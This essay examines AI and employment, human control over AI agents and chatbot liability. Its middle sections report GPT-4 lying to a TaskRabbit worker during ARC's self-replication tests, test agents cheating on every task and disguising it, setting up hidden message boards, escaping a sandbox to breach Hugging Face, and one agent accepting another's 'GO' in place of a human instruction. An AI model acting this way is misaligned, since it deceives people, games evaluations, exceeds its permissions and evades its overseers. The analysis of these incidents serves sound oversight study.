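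In Romero's more cheerful version, the person who replaces you will be you, once you have started using AI. This describes the eight who stay but doesn't help the other two.

The calculation leaves out several factors. If the employer keeps its price the same and takes the gain as profit, sales don't grow and it needs only eight people, whatever the value of *e*. A company that adopts AI early may take customers from its rivals and add staff while the industry as a whole loses jobs. People who lose jobs in one industry may find them in another. The formula can't predict whether AI will raise unemployment across a country, but it shows that the effect on an industry's jobs depends on customer demand as well as workers' skills.

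In a similar case from Brynjolfsson and McAfee's own article, Udacity, an online education company, used machine learning to suggest replies to its salespeople in a chat room. The salespeople became 54 per cent more effective and could serve twice as many customers at once. The economists presented this as proof that machine learning complements people, since the humans stayed in charge. The humans did stay in charge, but about half as many of them could have served the same number of customers.

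### What the studies measured

Two months before Altman gave senators his line about tasks and jobs, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI, its research affiliate OpenResearch and the University of Pennsylvania had estimated how many of workers' tasks a large language model could speed up. *GPTs are GPTs* (2023) used a US government database that breaks occupations down into tasks. People and GPT-4 both judged whether access to a model could at least halve the time each task took without making the result worse. The team estimated that about 80 per cent of American workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed in this sense, and that about 19 per cent had at least half exposed.

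These figures fit "tasks, not jobs" fairly well, because far more people would have a few of their tasks affected than would have most of them affected. But they are forecasts based on descriptions of tasks, not on observations of people at work. They also include the effects of software that developers had yet to build on top of the models. And if a task takes half the time, an employer may get more work from the same staff or employ fewer people. Eloundou and colleagues did not try to predict which would happen.

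The claim that AI makes people more productive is easier to test. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with access took about 40 per cent less time, and evaluators rated their work about 18 per cent better. The experiment was short and the tasks stood alone, so nobody faced the consequences of a bad report.

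Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied a real workplace in *Generative AI at Work*, released in April 2023. A software company gave its customer support agents an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. The company introduced it gradually to more than 5,000 agents, so the researchers could compare those who already had it with those still waiting. Agents did not get the assistant in random order, but the comparison is still a good one. Business Insider reported that productivity rose by 14 per cent on average, and by 34 per cent for new or less skilled workers. The most experienced agents gained very little.

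This is strong evidence that people with AI outperform people without it, at least among beginners in one kind of job, but it doesn't show who keeps the job. Customers do not usually contact a help desk more often when it becomes cheaper to run. If demand stayed the same, a 14 per cent gain in productivity would let 8.8 agents do the work of ten.

Brynjolfsson, who had worked on both the managers' version of the slogan and the customer support study, later studied actual employment with Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen. They used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The first version of their paper, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most AI-exposed occupations, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13 per cent since late 2022 relative to others their age. Employment of older workers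 in the same occupations had held steady or grown. In the August 2026 update, the gap for young workers had reached 19 per cent.

That update, whose title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, found that most workers had not lost their jobs to AI, contrary to predictions of a general collapse. But the losses fell on young workers, who were probably at least as comfortable with chatbots as their older colleagues. 22-year-olds should have been among the safest if knowing how to use AI were enough to protect a worker.

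The customer support study makes this more puzzling, because beginners had gained the most from the assistant. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen suggested that AI substitutes for the book learning that graduates bring to their first job, and much less for what people learn through experience. They also found the declines in occupations where people mainly used AI to automate work, but not where they mainly used it for assistance. That is closer to AI displacing workers than to rival workers displacing them. The word "replace" also doesn't quite describe what happens to graduates who can't find a first job, since they haven't lost one.

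There are other explanations for the missing jobs. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and stopped when interest rates rose, about the time ChatGPT came out. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing more and less exposed occupations within the same company, so a firm that cut back everywhere would not produce the pattern. Remote work is harder to rule out. The jobs most exposed to AI are mostly desk jobs that can be done from home, and employers with remote staff may prefer recruits who need no training. In the 2025 version, the pattern remained when the researchers left out jobs suited to remote work. This counts against the remote work explanation but is not decisive, because leaving out those jobs also removes many of the most exposed ones.

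In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI in late 2023 and 2024, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who had taken up chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but there was no noticeable effect on their earnings or hours, and the data ruled out average effects of more than about 1 per cent. The study covers an earlier period, when the models were much weaker, and its findings may not hold in America. Still, they count against the claim made in 2023 that non-users were about to be left behind.

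It also comes closest to testing the slogan, since it compares users with non-users. But neither it nor the other studies measure whether users displace non-users, so the most repeated prediction about AI and work remains untested in its literal form. The experiments measure how much people produce, and the payroll study counts jobs by age and occupation without recording who used AI. To test the slogan properly, researchers would have to know whether each worker used AI, who lost a job, and who did that person's work afterwards.

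Businesses and universities have kept repeating the slogan. Alliance Manchester Business School's *AI won't replace you* supports a version of it with a survey in which 64 per cent of respondents agreed that AI would improve their performance at work. But workers' expectation that they will perform better does not show that they will keep their jobs or take anyone else's.

### What lab leaders said later

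In June 2024, Murati of OpenAI told an audience at Dartmouth College that AI might eliminate some creative jobs, but that perhaps those jobs "shouldn't have been there in the first place", according to Business Insider. Altman had also told the Senate that some jobs would disappear, but he had promised better ones, while Murati's remark offered little to the people doing the jobs at risk.

Amodei went much further in May 2025, when he told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He said AI companies had a duty to be honest about what was coming. The slogan offers no comfort if half the entry-level jobs disappear, because half of the applicants can't save themselves by learning the software, and many of them will already know it well. But Amodei did not show how he arrived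 at his figures, and his range for unemployment is wide, from the level of a bad recession to one approaching the worst years of the 1930s.

Newport's *Why Isn't AI Taking Our Jobs?* reports that in February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, predicted that AI would reach "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. Suleyman, like Altman before him, was talking about tasks. But "tasks, not jobs" is reassuring only if some tasks are left for people, and "most if not all" leaves very few. Even if a model passes every test by then, companies may take years to reorganise around it, and for some tasks the law will still require a human being or customers will still want one.

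A few months after Suleyman's forecast, AI executives' tone changed again. Newport, a computer scientist who writes about work, reports that Altman told a conference in Australia he was "delighted" to have been wrong about AI causing a "jobs apocalypse". Amodei was now saying that AI would replace large parts of existing jobs and change what employees did, but not replace the jobs themselves. Newport had interviewed small-business owners who used AI heavily, and found that they were mostly making rough little programs to simplify their own work. He had made similar programs for a consulting firm in a summer job at school, and none of the firm's consultants lost their jobs as a result.

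Amodei's newer view is close to what Altman told the senators in 2023, and it has the same gap. If AI takes over half of every job in a ten-person office, each person can do twice as much. The office needs only five people, unless its customers want much more of what it sells.

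## Whether the systems were under human control, from GPT-4 to the agents of 2026

On ABC, Altman argued that people controlled ChatGPT because it waited for someone to give it an input. It did wait for input, but a program could supply GPT-4's inputs as easily as a person could. OpenAI already knew this, having published a document the day before the interview that described how outside testers had built such a program.

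### One request, hundreds of actions

An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal without a person directing each step. Developers in 2023 did not need a new kind of model to make one. They needed a short program, often called a scaffold, which worked like this:

1. A person typed a goal, such as "compare the five best-selling waterproof headphones and write a report".
2. The program sent the model the goal, a list of the actions available (searching the web, saving a file, running code) and a request to choose one.
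3. The model replied with text, as it always does. The reply might name the web search and the words to look for.
4. The program read the reply and ran the search.
5. The program added the results to the text so far and sent all of it back to the model as the next input.
6. The program repeated steps 3 to 5 until the model's reply contained an agreed word for "finished", the money ran out or somebody stopped it.

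The model still runs only when it receives an input, but after the first one, the program supplies the inputs. If each turn of the loop takes five seconds, one sentence from a person leads to 720 actions in an hour.

OpenAI itself released part of this machinery on 23 March 2023. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced add-ons that let ChatGPT look up current information, run computations and use other companies' services. Willison (2023), a programmer's blog, explained that ChatGPT could call an outside service and use the response in the rest of its answer. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT's new plugins will deliver real-time stats*, ChatGPT would be able to book a flight or order a takeaway. OpenAI called the plugins "tools designed specifically for language models", so the model was now a user of tools.

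A week later, on 30 March, Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer in Edinburgh, uploaded Auto-GPT (Fortune, 2023), a complete loop of the kind described above. ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents* (2023) explained that a single request to Auto-GPT could do the work of many prompts to ChatGPT.

In Time's *In the Rush to AI, We Can’t Afford to Trust Big Tech*, Marcus wrote that OpenAI had released plug-ins a month after GPT-4 and that they "quickly led others to develop" Auto-GPT. The plug-ins actually came nine days after GPT-4. Auto-GPT did follow them, but it is doubtful that they led to it. OpenAI at first gave plug-ins only to a "small set" of users, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI debuts new plugin feature for ChatGPT* (2023), and Richards didn't need them. He used OpenAI's API, a service through which a developer's own software sends text to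 a model and gets text back. The plug-in announcement may have encouraged people to try such things, but the API made Auto-GPT possible. Marcus's broader worry still applies, because any developer with API access could build an agent that OpenAI hadn't planned.

Auto-GPT worked badly. It often repeated steps it had already finished, lost track of its goal or switched to side tasks, and its users paid OpenAI for every turn of the loop. The project's documentation called it an experiment and warned that it might not do well on complicated real work. By default, Auto-GPT asked the user to approve each action, though users could switch this off.

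A model that was impressive in conversation made a poor agent because its chance of failing grew with each step a task required. If a task needs *n* steps, each step succeeds with probability *p*, and any mistake ruins the task, the chance of finishing is *p*^*n*.

| Chance that each step succeeds | Chance of finishing 10 steps | Chance of finishing 100 steps | Length of task with an even chance of success |
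|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 14 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 693 steps |

Real agents can notice some mistakes and try again, so the formula underestimates them. But it shows how a modest improvement in the model can turn a useless agent into a capable one without any change to the loop.

### What OpenAI reported about directing GPT-4

The day before the ABC interview, OpenAI published GPT-4's system card as an attachment to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI's staff and outside experts had examined two versions of the model: an early one that followed instructions but had few safeguards, and one close to the version OpenAI released.

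OpenAI had become better at directing its models. On a standard set of sentence openings that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic continuations 0.73 per cent of the time, compared with 6.48 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. People who compared the two models' answers without knowing which was which preferred GPT-4's on 70 per cent of prompts.

The failures were harder to measure. OpenAI published prompts that had produced harmful answers in an early version of GPT-4, next to the newer version's replies. Most of the newer replies are polite refusals. But when a tester asked for a way to express hatred of Jews that Twitter would not take down, the newer version still wrote a hostile sentence about them, in more formal words. OpenAI wrote that models remained "quite brittle" after training on human feedback, particularly where its instructions to the people rating answers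 were vague. The early version also refused harmless requests.

OpenAI had also paid people to try to break its rules and had trained the model on the results, which helped but did not "fully solve" jailbreaks. It explained that this kind of training changes how a model behaves but leaves the ability to produce harmful text "latent" in it. Jailbreaks also complicate Altman's claim that people were in control, because a jailbroken model does what its user wants while its developer has lost control of it.

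### What OpenAI could predict

OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 made things up, and that this could get worse as the model improved, because users who find a model right about subjects they know start to trust it on subjects they don't and stop checking. OpenAI's training had raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, from around 30 per cent in an earlier version to around 60, but a user still couldn't tell in advance which answers would be wrong. OpenAI urged developers not to imply that the model was human, because users might rely on it too much. Altman gave Fridman much the same reason for not calling it a creature.

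OpenAI also wrote that more powerful models often develop abilities nobody intended, and that it was worried about long-term planning, gathering power and resources, and increasingly "agentic" behaviour. It added that "agentic" was not meant to humanise the models or to refer to sentience. So by mid-March 2023 OpenAI had acknowledged in writing that a system could pursue goals without being a creature in Altman's sense, but Altman mostly left this out of his public statements that spring.

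A model's abilities also depended on the software connected to it. One tester connected an early version of GPT-4 to programs for searching the scientific literature and ordering chemicals. Starting from a leukaemia drug, the combined system found similar compounds that were for sale. OpenAI concluded that developers should test powerful models together with the tools, people and organisations they would work with, which is much harder than testing a model alone.

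### Whether GPT-4 could copy itself

OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, early access to GPT-4 to find out whether the model could gather resources and make copies of itself. Altman later described this danger to senators as a model escaping "into the wild".

ARC put GPT-4 in a loop. Its program let the model run code, reason in writing and hand work to copies of itself. The question was whether such a program, running on a rented computer with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. ARC tested parts of this separately. The tasks included:

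- tricking a particular person with a fraudulent message
- installing another language model on a new server
- making a sensible overall plan that took account of its own weak points
- hiding its traces on the computer it was using
- hiring people online to do simple jobs

In the most famous episode, the model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked, half joking, whether he was dealing with a robot. ARC's staff had told the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and he supplied the answer.

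The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 could produce a fitting lie when a lie helped with the task, but weak evidence that it could act alone. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) notes that ARC's fuller account revealed "heavy human scaffolding", meaning that people had done a good deal to set up the episode.

ARC found the models ineffective at the whole task, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources without help. OpenAI was right to say "probably", because the test had serious limits. ARC worked with early versions and never had the final one, which could handle longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for this kind of work. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge the released model reliably, but it released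 the model without either step.

Later work supported the negative result for models of that generation. In 2023 Kinniment, Sato and colleagues built four simple agents and gave them 12 tasks of this kind, but the agents managed only the easiest (*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*). ARC's evaluation team, which later became the independent organisation METR, thought it "highly unlikely" that casual users of those versions of GPT-4 or Claude could get close to the danger point without fine-tuning (*ARC Evals new report*). The team also found that better scaffolds and prompts made a big difference, so an outsider could improve an agent without changing the model. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reported that OpenAI's next major model failed all 100 trials of self-copying, though it completed some of the steps.

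### Stopping GPT-4 and answering for it

OpenAI had good control over GPT-4 in the sense that it could stop it. GPT-4 ran on computers that OpenAI and Microsoft controlled, and it could not copy itself anywhere else. OpenAI used software and human reviewers to look for forbidden uses, and it could warn, suspend or ban an account. It could also retrain the model or withdraw it. OpenAI did have the off switch that Altman had joked about with Fridman. It used it in the same week that it announced the plug-ins, taking ChatGPT offline for a time because a bug had shown some users other people's data, according to the newsletter *What Did OpenAI Do This Week?* (2023).

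A user could close the window, ask for another answer or, with Auto-GPT, refuse to approve the next action. These options gave users real control, but less than it seems, because a user can only reject a bad answer after recognising that it is bad.

None of this applied to a model whose weights were public. Copies of Meta's LLaMA leaked onto the internet in early March 2023, and Meta could not recall them.

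OpenAI had rules about who was responsible for GPT-4, but the law was still unsettled. The company forbade customers to use the model for legal or health advice or for high-risk government decisions such as policing. It also expected developers who built products on the model to do much of the work of preventing misplaced trust. These rules gave OpenAI grounds to blame anyone who broke its terms, but they did not help a person who followed the terms and still received a false answer.

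### From minutes to hours

METR, the former ARC team, measures the progress of agents by what it calls a time horizon. Its researchers time skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and give the same tasks to an AI agent. The 50 per cent time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that the agent completes in half of its attempts. It corresponds to the last column of the table above, except that METR counts minutes of human work instead of steps.

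METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated GPT-4's task-completion time horizon at about three and a half minutes and that of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 214 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in May 2026, at least 270 times GPT-4's figure, or about eight doublings in three years.

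These figures come with several warnings from METR:

- The success rate is only 50 per cent. An agent with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, and few employers would put up with that.
- The hours are human hours. The agent may need much less time, or more.
- METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable, because its present collection has too few tasks that long. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower limit at the edge of what it can measure.
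- The estimates change with the method. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives METR's earlier figure for GPT-5, 2 hours and 17 minutes, well below the 214 minutes in the revised set of tasks. A correction in March 2026 then lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent.

The growth remains despite these warnings, since even a twofold error amounts to only one doubling out of eight. But the time horizon measures ability, and an able agent may still do exactly as it is told. The horizon matters for control because a person who hands over two days' work in one instruction has fewer chances to notice that something has gone wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* estimated that an agent would need a horizon of weeks to copy itself reliably without help, which was a long way off in 2025 and is much closer now.

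Anthropic has reported a similar change inside the company. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) claimed that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged into its own software in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. No outsider has checked the figure, and Anthropic has an interest in it because it sells Claude to programmers. A count of code is also a crude measure, since a machine can write many routine lines while a person makes the few decisions that matter. People at Anthropic still decide what to build and what to accept, so this is not the self-rewriting program that Altman had told Remnick would scare him. But checking all the code is difficult, and Yudkowsky's old objection that people approve on trust what they cannot check now applies to the software of the company that makes the model.

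### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Each worked in a sandbox, a virtual computer cut off from the internet. OpenAI had left out some of the safeguards it puts on its products to measure the models' full ability.

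OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some may have had no solution, but the agents rarely gave up. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), stuck agents found a way to leave notes for one another in a shared part of OpenAI's systems, which became a message board, and then found a way onto the internet. Some went looking for answers on Hugging Face, where they used exposed passwords and previously unknown flaws to get in.

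Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined the agents' conduct for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary of their findings, Greenblatt (2026) reported that about 1,200 agents used the message board and 700 of them joined the attack. Within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on every task. They then spent days trying to make the cheating look legitimate, because they had read a paper about the test and assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by cheating. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and the most common reason agents gave for joining it was to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI's version of the scoring did not in fact check for cheating, so the break-in did not improve their results.

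People had started every one of these test runs, so in the first sense of control the agents resembled the ChatGPT of 2023. But nobody had asked for an attack on another company, and OpenAI wrote that the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". In the clearest example, one agent noted in its reasoning that its instructions covered the test target and not Hugging Face, and it paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent accepted this as authorisation in place of a person's instruction and carried on.

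Some agents did keep to their instructions. A few left the message board, and one wrote that what it saw there was "clearly unethical". The same training had evidently produced both kinds of behaviour, which makes it hard to predict how an agent will act. OpenAI had tested the sandbox and believed that it would hold. It noticed the warning signs only afterwards, when it reviewed its records and found that attempts to probe the system and find hidden answers had become more common during the research model's training, and that the training had rewarded them.

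The record on stopping the agents is mixed. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates:

- In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet when it should not have.
- On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop the run.
- On 5 July, after an outage, OpenAI took the affected system offline and began to repair it. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had built a new message board.
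- From 11 to 13 July agents broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it.
- On 19 July OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own network, and the next day it connected this with Hugging Face.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) described these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI could stop the agents, but this was of little use for more than a week after the attack began, because it didn't know that it needed to. Once it understood what the agents were doing, it ended the runs and locked the research model away.

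OpenAI argued, with some justification, that the test was unlike its products. When it repeated the conditions with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software, the models' tendency to break into systems fell more than a hundredfold. It also found that its monitoring programs, which read an agent's written reasoning and were not running during these tests, would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Both claims are OpenAI's own. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and read about 1,300 transcripts, but their agreement with the company excluded the effectiveness of its safeguards from their review. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had also asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July, which leaves out most of the missed warnings.

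OpenAI now requires such monitoring on its most capable models whenever they use tools in training or tests. If a serious alarm goes off and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the work. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown" for the worst cases. This is sensible, because agents act faster than people can read. It also means that a program would stop the work, following rules that people wrote beforehand.

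In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had also broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst ones, The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. On 20 September, despite OpenAI's new controls, another of its agents got round a restriction on internet access during training, the Press Trust of India reported. This time OpenAI stopped the run, then paused other training and tool use for its most capable models.

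### "Just completing a task"

Defenders of the tool description reply that agents still act on human instructions. The breach gives them some support, because the agent was trying very hard to solve a problem a person had given it and showed no sign of having ambitions of its own. Fortune (2026) wrote that the AI was "just completing a task", and OpenAI saw no malice in it. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, who helped write his company's account, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had even been fairly cautious.

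The reply is correct that a person started the system. Every action in the breach followed from a test that someone at OpenAI launched, just as every ChatGPT reply in 2023 followed from a person's message. If human control meant only that a person starts the system, Altman's remark on ABC would still be true.

Even if an agent is following an instruction, it does not follow that people direct what it does. If a manager tells a courier to deliver a parcel by noon and the courier steals a car to do it, the courier is, in a way, following the instruction, but no one would say that the manager directed the theft. The more steps an agent takes between the instruction and the result, the more its conduct depends on its training and on what it encounters along the way, including messages from other agents. Knowing the instruction also does not make that conduct predictable, since OpenAI knew exactly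 what it had asked for and was still surprised.

Whether people can stop an agent is a separate question, which depends on monitoring and on where the agent is running. OpenAI's agents ran on OpenAI's computers. If an agent could copy itself elsewhere, it would still be following its original instruction after the person who gave that instruction could no longer withdraw it.

The reply gives the most support to the last sense of control, that someone answers for the system, though perhaps not in the way its defenders intend. If agents only carry out human instructions, somebody is always responsible for what they do, and a company can't plead that the machine acted by itself. The breach is an easy case because OpenAI trained the model, wrote the instructions, chose to leave out the safeguards and owned the computers. OpenAI accepted that the incident "should never have occurred". Hawley,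 who had questioned Altman about AI and elections in 2023, opened a Senate inquiry into the breach in September, according to Axios. Responsibility for an ordinary customer's agent will be harder to assign, because one company may have trained the model, a second written the scaffold and a third set the goal, and each will be able to point to an instruction that somebody else gave.

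## What purposes the reassurances served

If an AI system is a tool, whoever gave it the instruction looks responsible for what it did. That suits the company that made it, but it does not prove that Altman or anyone else chose the word for that reason. A shopkeeper who warns his customers of rain will sell more umbrellas, and he may still be warning them because he has seen the forecast. Effects like the extra sales are fairly easy to find. Evidence of a purpose comes in four main kinds:

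- The speaker's stated reason. People rarely announce a selfish one, so this counts for more when the speaker had little to gain.
- The question he was answering. The same sentence can serve one purpose in a chat about pronouns and another in a hearing about jobs.
- What the company did when two purposes conflicted. If it says people should not mistake its product for a person, but a more human product would sell better, its choice is revealing.
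- Papers written for officials or colleagues instead of the public. Court filings are weaker evidence, because lawyers write them to win a case, often years after the event.

The speakers may have wanted to correct a misunderstanding, to calm people and get them to use the products, to share responsibility with users, to influence regulation, or to avoid the treatment social media companies were getting.

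### Correcting a mistake

Altman told Fridman that people who saw ChatGPT as a creature would rely on it for things it could not do. There is good evidence that he meant it. He had little to gain from saying this near the end of a long podcast, when nobody had asked him about lawsuits or licences. OpenAI had also warned developers, in the GPT-4 system card published earlier that month, not to imply that the model was human.

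This explanation fits Altman's Senate testimony less well. He was answering a question about jobs there, so he was probably using the phrase to calm people who feared losing theirs.

The wording also probably makes little difference. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Nanna Inie, Stefania Druga and colleagues (2024) ran a survey experiment in which 954 people read about fictitious AI products, described either in human-like terms or with those terms removed. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human-like terms. The kind of product seemed to matter more than the language.

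In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (2025), Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming asked 410 people how far a language model had various mental states, then gave them a decision task in which they could change their answers after seeing a model's advice. Those who credited the model with more intelligence took more of its advice, while those who credited it with feelings and experiences tended to take less. These correlations do not prove that changing people's beliefs would change their behaviour. They do suggest that Altman identified a real danger but blamed the wrong belief for it. People seem to over-rely on a chatbot because they think it is intelligent, and they can think that even if they see it as a tool.

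A product's design may influence people more than a description of it does. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Robin Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which 3,500 people in ten countries conversed with an AI system. More human-like designs made people see the system as more human but did not raise trust everywhere. Some design choices that increased trust in Brazil reduced it in Japan.

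OpenAI's own designs became more human-like from September 2023, when the company gave ChatGPT spoken voices. In May 2024 it demonstrated a voice that laughed and teased. Altman marked the demonstration by posting the word "her", the title of a film about a man who falls in love with his computer's operating system. In October 2025 he wrote that ChatGPT should "act like a friend" if a user wanted it to.

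None of this proves that Altman's warning was insincere. He had told Fridman that some lifelike features might work, and a voice is a great help to someone who is driving or cannot see well. But discouraging people from seeing the product as a creature conflicted with making it enjoyable to talk to, and OpenAI mostly chose the second. Altman wanted to correct that mistake, though evidently not enough to sacrifice much for it.

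### Calming fear and finding customers

The replacement slogan was more obviously useful to people with something to sell. A worker who expects to lose his job to a colleague using AI, rather than to AI itself, has a reason to buy an AI subscription instead of opposing the technology. Huang, who told graduates that an expert with AI might take their jobs, sold the chips that AI runs on. Ng, who used the slogan in Bangkok, had co-founded the online course company Coursera and ran another business that taught AI.

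At the Senate hearing, IBM offered much the same advice as the slogan, without using its words. In Hendrix's transcript, Montgomery says the most important thing is to prepare workers for "partnering with AI technologies and using them". IBM sold AI to those workers' employers and, according to Montgomery, also had a training platform with 7 million learners and more than a thousand courses.

Self-interest does not reliably predict who said what, however. Langlotz was reassuring his fellow radiologists, and Baldwin was an economist who was not selling a chatbot. Amodei, whose company was selling one, predicted in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. A frightening forecast can also help sell software, because employers see how much they might save on wages. If a company gains from both reassurance and alarm, that gain cannot explain why a speaker chose one over the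 other.

Altman gave the senators two reasons to doubt that he was looking for customers. He told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI and earned only enough for health insurance. He also said OpenAI would love people to use its products less, because it was short of GPUs, the chips that run the models. The first reason concerns his personal motives, not the company's. The second concerns a temporary shortage, and a company that can't serve more customers now may still want a good reputation.

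The best evidence for this purpose is the advice that came with the slogan. Huang told graduates to run, and Lakhani told business leaders to set up training camps. Both men said they wanted people to start using AI, and offering comfort was secondary.

### Sharing responsibility with users

When Altman told the senators that "tool users" bore responsibility too, he was answering a question about liability, so sharing responsibility was plainly part of his purpose. An older experiment suggests that the word "tool" can shift responsibility towards users. Ziv Epstein and colleagues (2020), in *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, described an AI system that had helped produce a picture either as a tool or as something more like an agent. The tool wording moved responsibility towards the artist who had used the system, and the agent wording moved it towards the people who had built it. The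 study was about art, and nobody had been hurt, so it is only a rough guide to what a jury would do.

In court, "tool" is a risky word for a manufacturer. Under strict product liability, American law generally holds the maker of a defective product liable for the injuries it causes, even if the maker took reasonable care. A service provider, such as an accountant, is usually liable only if he was careless. A company that only wanted to avoid lawsuits would therefore do better to call ChatGPT a service. According to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026), OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a software-based service.

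The best-known test of these arguments is the case of Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT had advised him on how to kill himself (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). They claim wrongful death, negligence and product liability. Their product liability claim is that ChatGPT was defective because it did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, a 2026 article on a University of Minnesota law journal site.

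In its November 2025 answer to the lawsuit, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam's death and wrote that any harm came at least partly from his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the chatbot. Futurism, which quoted the filing, reported that the company also accused him of breaking its terms of service by using ChatGPT while underage. The terms forbade users to seek advice about self-harm. OpenAI also pointed to a clause, quoted by TechSpot, in which users agree not to rely on the output "as a sole source of truth or factual information". Altman had given ABC's viewers much the same advice in 2023, and it was sensible, but OpenAI was now using it as a legal defence against Adam's parents.

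OpenAI also claimed that ChatGPT had directed Adam to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. OpenAI said the family had quoted his conversations selectively. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Carrier Management (2025). After the family sued, OpenAI announced controls that let parents limit teenagers' use and receive an alert if a child may be in distress.

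Altman's own testimony makes the word "unforeseeable" harder to defend. Ossoff had asked him in 2023 how he was thinking about children. In Hendrix's transcript, Altman says users must be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but "people get around those safeguards all the time". OpenAI therefore tried to "just design a safe product", and refused some requests it would have allowed if all its users were adults. He told Hirono that the requests it refused included those for content encouraging self-harm. Marcus had already told the same hearing that another language model seemed to have played a part in a person's suicide.

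In May 2023, OpenAI knew that children would get around its rules and that chatbots might encourage self-harm. This does not decide the case, because a company can foresee a kind of accident and still take proper care to prevent it. The family must show that a defect or carelessness helped cause this death. But Altman told the senators that OpenAI designed for users who ignored the rules, which makes it harder to put all the blame on a user for ignoring them.

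No court has decided who was right. On 30 January 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered that Raine and similar California cases proceed together, and put them on hold until a trial judge took over. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) counted 12 lawsuits, and Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that by August the trial judge, Ethan Schulman, had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still waiting to learn whether OpenAI could be held legally responsible.

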